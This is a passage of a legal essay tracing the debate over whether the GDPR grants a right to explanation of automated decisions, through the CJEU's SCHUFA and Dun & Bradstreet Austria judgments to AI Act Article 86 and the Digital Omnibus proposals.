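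Wachter and colleagues do briefly discuss the word "meaningful", citing a German commentator, Boris Paal, for the view that "meaningful information" requires only basic information about an algorithm's logic. They also read the change of wording in the opposite direction from Selbst and Powles. They think the Directive's phrase, "knowledge of the logic", was more open because the GDPR surrounds its own phrase with language about the future. Selbst and Powles have the stronger argument here. A bare description of the method could satisfy "knowledge of the logic", while "meaningful information" has to be meaningful to someone. But the added word shows only that the duty is more demanding than before, and a clear general description might still satisfy it.

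One of Selbst and Powles's criticisms is unfair. They call it "simply an unfathomable reading" that the GDPR offers less protection concerning explanations than the Directive. But the sentence they quote compares the GDPR with "some current data protection laws in Europe based on the Directive", not with the Directive itself. German law, which gave people the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, was plausibly such a law. Wachter and colleagues also suggested that the GDPR narrows the right of access itself, and the criticism would have been fairer if directed at that claim.

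### Trade secrets

Wachter and colleagues expected that controllers could invoke trade secrets to limit even a right to information about system functionality. Selbst and Powles object that the precedents for this come from national laws under the Directive, and that the GDPR shifts the balance towards explanation. They also find it inconsistent that Wachter and colleagues refuse to derive a right from Recital 71 but derive a restriction from Recitals 47 and 63 without any supporting article.

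The inconsistency is smaller than it looks, because Selbst and Powles themselves use Recital 71 to interpret a right that an article grants. Wachter and colleagues also have some support in the articles. They cite Article 23, which allows EU and national legislators to restrict the right of access to protect other interests. But this doesn't make trade secrets an automatic reason to refuse, the conclusion Selbst and Powles were resisting. The EU Court of Justice later required controllers to submit a claimed secret to a court or supervisory authority for assessment, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025).

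### The nearest thing to a reply

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi do not appear to have published a point-by-point reply to Selbst and Powles. The closest is a paper that Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote with Russell. They list Selbst and Powles's article among the contributions to the debate but do not discuss its arguments. They repeat that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation, and refer readers to the original paper for why Articles 13 to 15 do not create one in practice.

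They also argue that Articles 13 to 15 were not designed to help people contest decisions, which bears directly on the functional test. They again point out that these articles do not refer to Article 22(3), which contains the right to contest, and add that an earlier draft would have referred to all of Article 22. This is weak evidence, because the articles refer to Article 22 to identify which decisions the duty covers, and paragraph 3 does not describe any decisions.

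A narrower reading of Article 12 is more troublesome for Selbst and Powles, who rely on the controller's duty to "facilitate" the exercise of rights. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell take this to mean that the controller must tell people which rights they have, provide a channel such as a web portal and respond in reasonable time, but need not supply the material for a complaint. They note that someone who wants to correct an error may have to check tens of thousands of records, because the controller does not have to say which ones influenced the decision. The word "facilitate" allows this reading, so Selbst and Powles' minimum standard depends more on the word "meaningful" and Article 5's fairness requirement than on Article 12.

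Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell nevertheless want controllers to give explanations that help people act, including by contesting a decision, and they propose a way to do this without disclosing the model. They nearly agree with Selbst and Powles about what an explanation is for, but still deny that the GDPR requires one for a specific decision.

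## What regulators, courts and legislators did next

In late 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for a person to get another result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. This gives her something she can check or act on without requiring the bank to disclose its formula.

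If the model is too complex to read, a computer has to search for the statement. Let x be the applicant's data, f the model and y′ the result she wanted. The computer looks for altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part shrinks as the altered data bring the model's output closer to the result she wanted, and the computer increases λ until the output is close enough. The second part, d, is the distance between the altered data and the real data, and it keeps the changes small. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies between people, so that pounds and years become comparable.

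A refusal usually has more than one counterfactual, and the controller chooses which to give. The applicant who scored 51 under the invented lender's rule would have reached the required 60 if she had not missed a payment, or if she had lived at her address for five years instead of two. If the lender mentions only the address, its statement is true, but she does not learn that the missed payment, the entry most worth disputing, lowered her score.

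### Scholars and authorities before the court cases

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé also read Articles 13 to 15 generously in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), published in the same journal issue as Selbst and Powles. By "legibility" they meant that information should be transparent and comprehensible, and should cover how a controller uses an algorithm in practice as well as how it is built. They also addressed when Article 22 applies, a question Selbst and Powles had set aside. In their view, nominal human involvement does not exempt a decision from the article, and price discrimination can count as a "significant" effect.

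Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, argued in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019) that the GDPR does include a right to explanation. She thought the debate over it had distracted people from the GDPR's wider rules for holding controllers to account, such as impact assessments.

Kaminski relied partly on guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party revised and adopted in final form on 6 February 2018. In the draft, the Working Party had denied that Article 15 gives a right to an explanation of a particular decision. It kept that position in substance, since the final text still contrasts information about envisaged consequences with "an explanation of a particular decision".

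Other passages of the final guidelines are more generous. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) quoted one under which the information should be "sufficiently comprehensive for the data subject to understand the reasons for the decision". (An Advocate General's published opinion advises the EU Court of Justice but does not bind it.) He also quoted the authorities' advice that controllers should disclose the factors they consider and the weight of each "on an aggregate level", which the authorities thought would help a person challenge the decision. But average weights can mislead an applicant whose case is unusual. Both sides of the dispute could cite the guidelines, and the authorities could not settle it because only the Court can give a binding interpretation of the GDPR.

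### A credit score as a decision

A credit bureau could still avoid the question by saying that it made no decision. This argument had helped SCHUFA in 2014, when Germany's Federal Court of Justice found that a human had made the actual decision. The EU Court of Justice considered SCHUFA's scores in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (Case C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that only its customers made decisions.

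The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22(1) if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, keep or end a contract. Otherwise, the lender would have owed the person an explanation it could not give, while the bureau, which knew how the score was calculated, would not have had to explain it. The Court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

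The judges did not say what an explanation must contain, but Advocate General Priit Pikamäe had addressed this in his opinion on the case. In the passages that Richard de la Tour quotes, Pikamäe wrote that the controller must explain in sufficient detail both the method of calculating the score and "the reasons for a certain result". He did not think the controller had to disclose the algorithm.

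### The ten-euro phone contract

The case that settled the point began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a woman identified in court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The bureau challenged the order, invoking a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the bureau had infringed Article 15(1)(h), or at least had not properly justified its failure to provide the information. The bureau had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The court did not think she could understand from this how the score came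 about.

CK then tried to enforce the ruling. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, refused on the ground that the bureau had already told her enough, although the bureau had added nothing since the ruling. She took the city to the Administrative Court of Vienna, which noticed that her credit standing was very good according to the information she had received, yet the phone operator had been told that she could not be trusted to pay 10 euros a month.

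The Viennese court appointed an expert to determine what the bureau had to disclose. The expert said it had to disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the bureau would also have to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

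In February 2022 the Viennese court referred many questions to the EU Court of Justice. It asked what makes information "meaningful", and whether the information must enable the person to contest the decision in a "real, profound and promising way". It also asked whether the person must be able to check that the information is true, and what happens when a controller claims a trade secret. The EU Court suspended the case until it had decided *SCHUFA*. The Viennese court then kept its questions, because the EU Court had not answered them in *SCHUFA*.

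### The Advocate General's opinion

Richard de la Tour delivered his opinion on 12 September 2024. He listed the papers by Goodman and Flaxman, Wachter and colleagues, Selbst and Powles, and Edwards and Veale among those that had enriched the debate. He relied on Selbst and Powles twice in his own argument, citing page 236 each time.

One is his conclusion that "meaningful information about the logic involved" must be understood "functionally". A person has to know the essential elements of the method and criteria to understand the result, and has to understand the result to express her view or contest the decision. The other is his view that controllers need not disclose information so technical that only experts can understand it, and that this includes algorithms. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, also noted that his functional reading closely resembled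 Selbst and Powles's.

Richard de la Tour was more specific than Selbst and Powles about what an explanation should contain. He thought the controller should describe the method, the criteria and their weighting, and give the reasons for the outcome. He also wanted the person to be able to check that there is "an objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. AlgoSoc saw a tension here, because a short explanation in plain language may not be enough to check anything. He suggested giving the person anonymised examples of similar cases. AlgoSoc doubted that other people's cases would let her verify her own result, and expected a strict test to push controllers towards simpler models for important decisions.

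### The judgment of 27 February 2025

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU found a right to explanation in Article 15(1)(h). It considered the article's wording, then its context, then its purpose.

The Court began by comparing the different language versions of "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Selbst and Powles had. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" stress usefulness, the Romanian word stresses relevance, and the Spanish and Polish words stress importance. The English and German words can mean both that the information is intelligible and that it has a certain value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a controller cannot pick the least demanding one. It also noted that the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic". It concluded that the phrase covers all relevant information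 about the procedure and principles by which a controller uses personal data automatically to obtain a specific result.

The CJEU read Article 15 in context with Article 12, which requires information to be concise, transparent and intelligible. It held that, for solely automated decisions, the main purpose of the right to this information is to let people effectively express their point of view and contest the decision. Those rights would not fully protect people who could not first understand the reasons for the decision. This account of the purpose mattered most for the old dispute, because Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had argued that the information duties were not designed to help people contest decisions, and the Court took the opposite view for Article 15.

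The judges then cited Recital 71, which mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, and adopted the Advocate General's statement that Article 15(1)(h) gives the person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism behind the decision works and of its result. They used the recital to interpret words in a binding article, as Selbst and Powles had expected courts to do, and did not treat it as a rule of its own.

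The judgment cites no scholars. It cites the point in Richard de la Tour's opinion where he speaks of a "functional approach" to the language versions, but not the point before it, where he calls for a functional understanding. Selbst and Powles therefore influenced the result at most indirectly.

The Court of Justice of the European Union set a standard for the explanation without listing the items it must contain. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the controller used in the decision, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from giving one. A complex mathematical formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's formula would therefore not have satisfied the duty by itself. The court's press release added that the person must understand how the controller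 used her data. The judgment, at least in English, mentions only which data, and unlike the Advocate General, the judges did not require the controller to disclose the weighting.

They said, as an example, that the Viennese court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, a method that two of the three scholars who had denied the right had helped to develop. The blog post *Right to explanation* cautions that the Court was responding to an unusual case, in which a high score had apparently led to a refusal, but says counterfactuals are likely to be useful more widely. A single counterfactual may still fall short, because an applicant who learns only that five years at her address would have changed the result does not learn that the lender also used her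 payment record.

### Checking whether the explanation is true

The CJEU did not adopt the Advocate General's test, which required the information to be complete enough for the person to check the link between method and result. It said only that a person who wants to check whether her personal data are accurate can rely on her general right of access to them, which comes from the opening words of Article 15(1) and not from point (h).

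CK's data, by contrast, may have been correct while the account of what the bureau did with them was not. Under the Court's ruling, she can demand the profile that the bureau prepared for the phone operator if the bureau had not given it to her. If the real profile differed from the one based on "equal weighting", the bureau must explain how it arrived at the real one. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a false account breaches the duty.

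A person therefore has a right to a true explanation but no clear right to the information needed to show that the one they received is false. CK could tell that something was wrong because the two results contradicted each other. Someone given a plausible but invented explanation would have no such clue and would probably need help from the supervisory authority, which can demand all the information it needs from the controller.

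### Whether the right covers specific decisions

Most of the evidence suggests that the judgment covers the reasons for an individual decision as well as how the system works in general. The judges referred to the reasons that led to the decision and an explanation of its result, and a counterfactual is always about one person's data. The press release's title refers to an explanation of how the decision was taken "in respect of him or her". *Right to explanation* reads the judgment this way, and so does *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary published a few days after it.

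A controller could still argue for a narrower reading. The operative part of the judgment, its formal answer, mentions only the "procedure and principles" applied to the person's data. The CJEU also repeated that the right of access forms a whole with the duties in Articles 13 and 14, which a controller often has to fulfil before making any decision. *Right to explanation* responds by citing an earlier judgment, *Österreichische Post*, which treated Article 15 as a genuine right of access that calls for more specific information than Articles 13 and 14 do. If the controller could answer a request by repeating its general notice, the person would gain nothing by asking. This seems right, and the narrow reading also fits badly with the Court's view that a person must understand the reasons for a decision before she contests it.

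### Who decides about trade secrets

Austrian law generally excluded the right of access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

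So the controller no longer makes the final decision about its own secrets. Richard de la Tour expected such conflicts to be uncommon, since a controller has to provide a plain explanation, not the algorithm, and will seldom have to reveal anything secret. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* is more cautious. Credit bureaus have long refused to disclose how they weight people's data, and if a bureau claims secrecy, consumers still cannot get this information directly and have to wait for an authority to decide. CK had won a final ruling in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later. The EU Court does not decide the underlying dispute, so it left the Viennese court to determine what the bureau had to tell her.

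### Article 86 of the AI Act

EU legislators had meanwhile written an explicit right to explanation into another law, the AI Act of 2024. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from an AI system the Act lists as high-risk. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

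Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. *Right to explanation* concludes that the 2025 judgment leaves Article 86 little scope, because almost every AI decision about a person involves personal data and so falls under the GDPR. On this view, Article 86 mainly adds an explanation of the system's role. That understates the difference between the two laws, because Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR guarantees an explanation only for solely automated decisions and Article 86 has no such condition. A borrower whose loan officer consulted an AI system but made the decision himself may have a claim only under the AI Act.

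Article 86 of the AI Act depends on the high-risk classification, so it will have little practical effect until the duties for high-risk systems apply. Those duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the law firm Steptoe notes, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The resulting AI omnibus moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include credit scoring.

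### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In the same month the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would also amend the GDPR. It would replace the Article 22 right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that controllers may make such decisions under the existing three conditions. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Companies could then automate more decisions, but they would still have to explain them, because the proposal would not change the safeguards in Article 22(3) or the wording of Article 15(1)(h). It would relax the duty to inform people under Article 13, but not for controllers that make solely automated decisions.

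The change to Article 12 would have been more dangerous for the right to explanation, because it would have let a controller refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person "abuses" their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A rejected applicant who wants an explanation to prepare a discrimination claim might fit that description, although Selbst and Powles had that use in mind. In 2023 the Court had held, in a case about a patient's medical records, that people need not give reasons for an access request.

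The member states softened this. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft of 20 February, would require the controller to demonstrate that the person has an "abusive intention". The examples include someone who requests access hoping to be refused and then claim compensation, and someone who offers to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. An applicant who only wants to contest a decision resembles neither. The draft also appears to drop the changes to Article 22, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, the European network of digital rights groups, which welcomed their removal.

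The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. White does not mention Article 12 or Article 22. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position too, and Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported on 25 October that it had none. The present wording of Articles 12 and 22 stays in force until the two institutions agree on a text.
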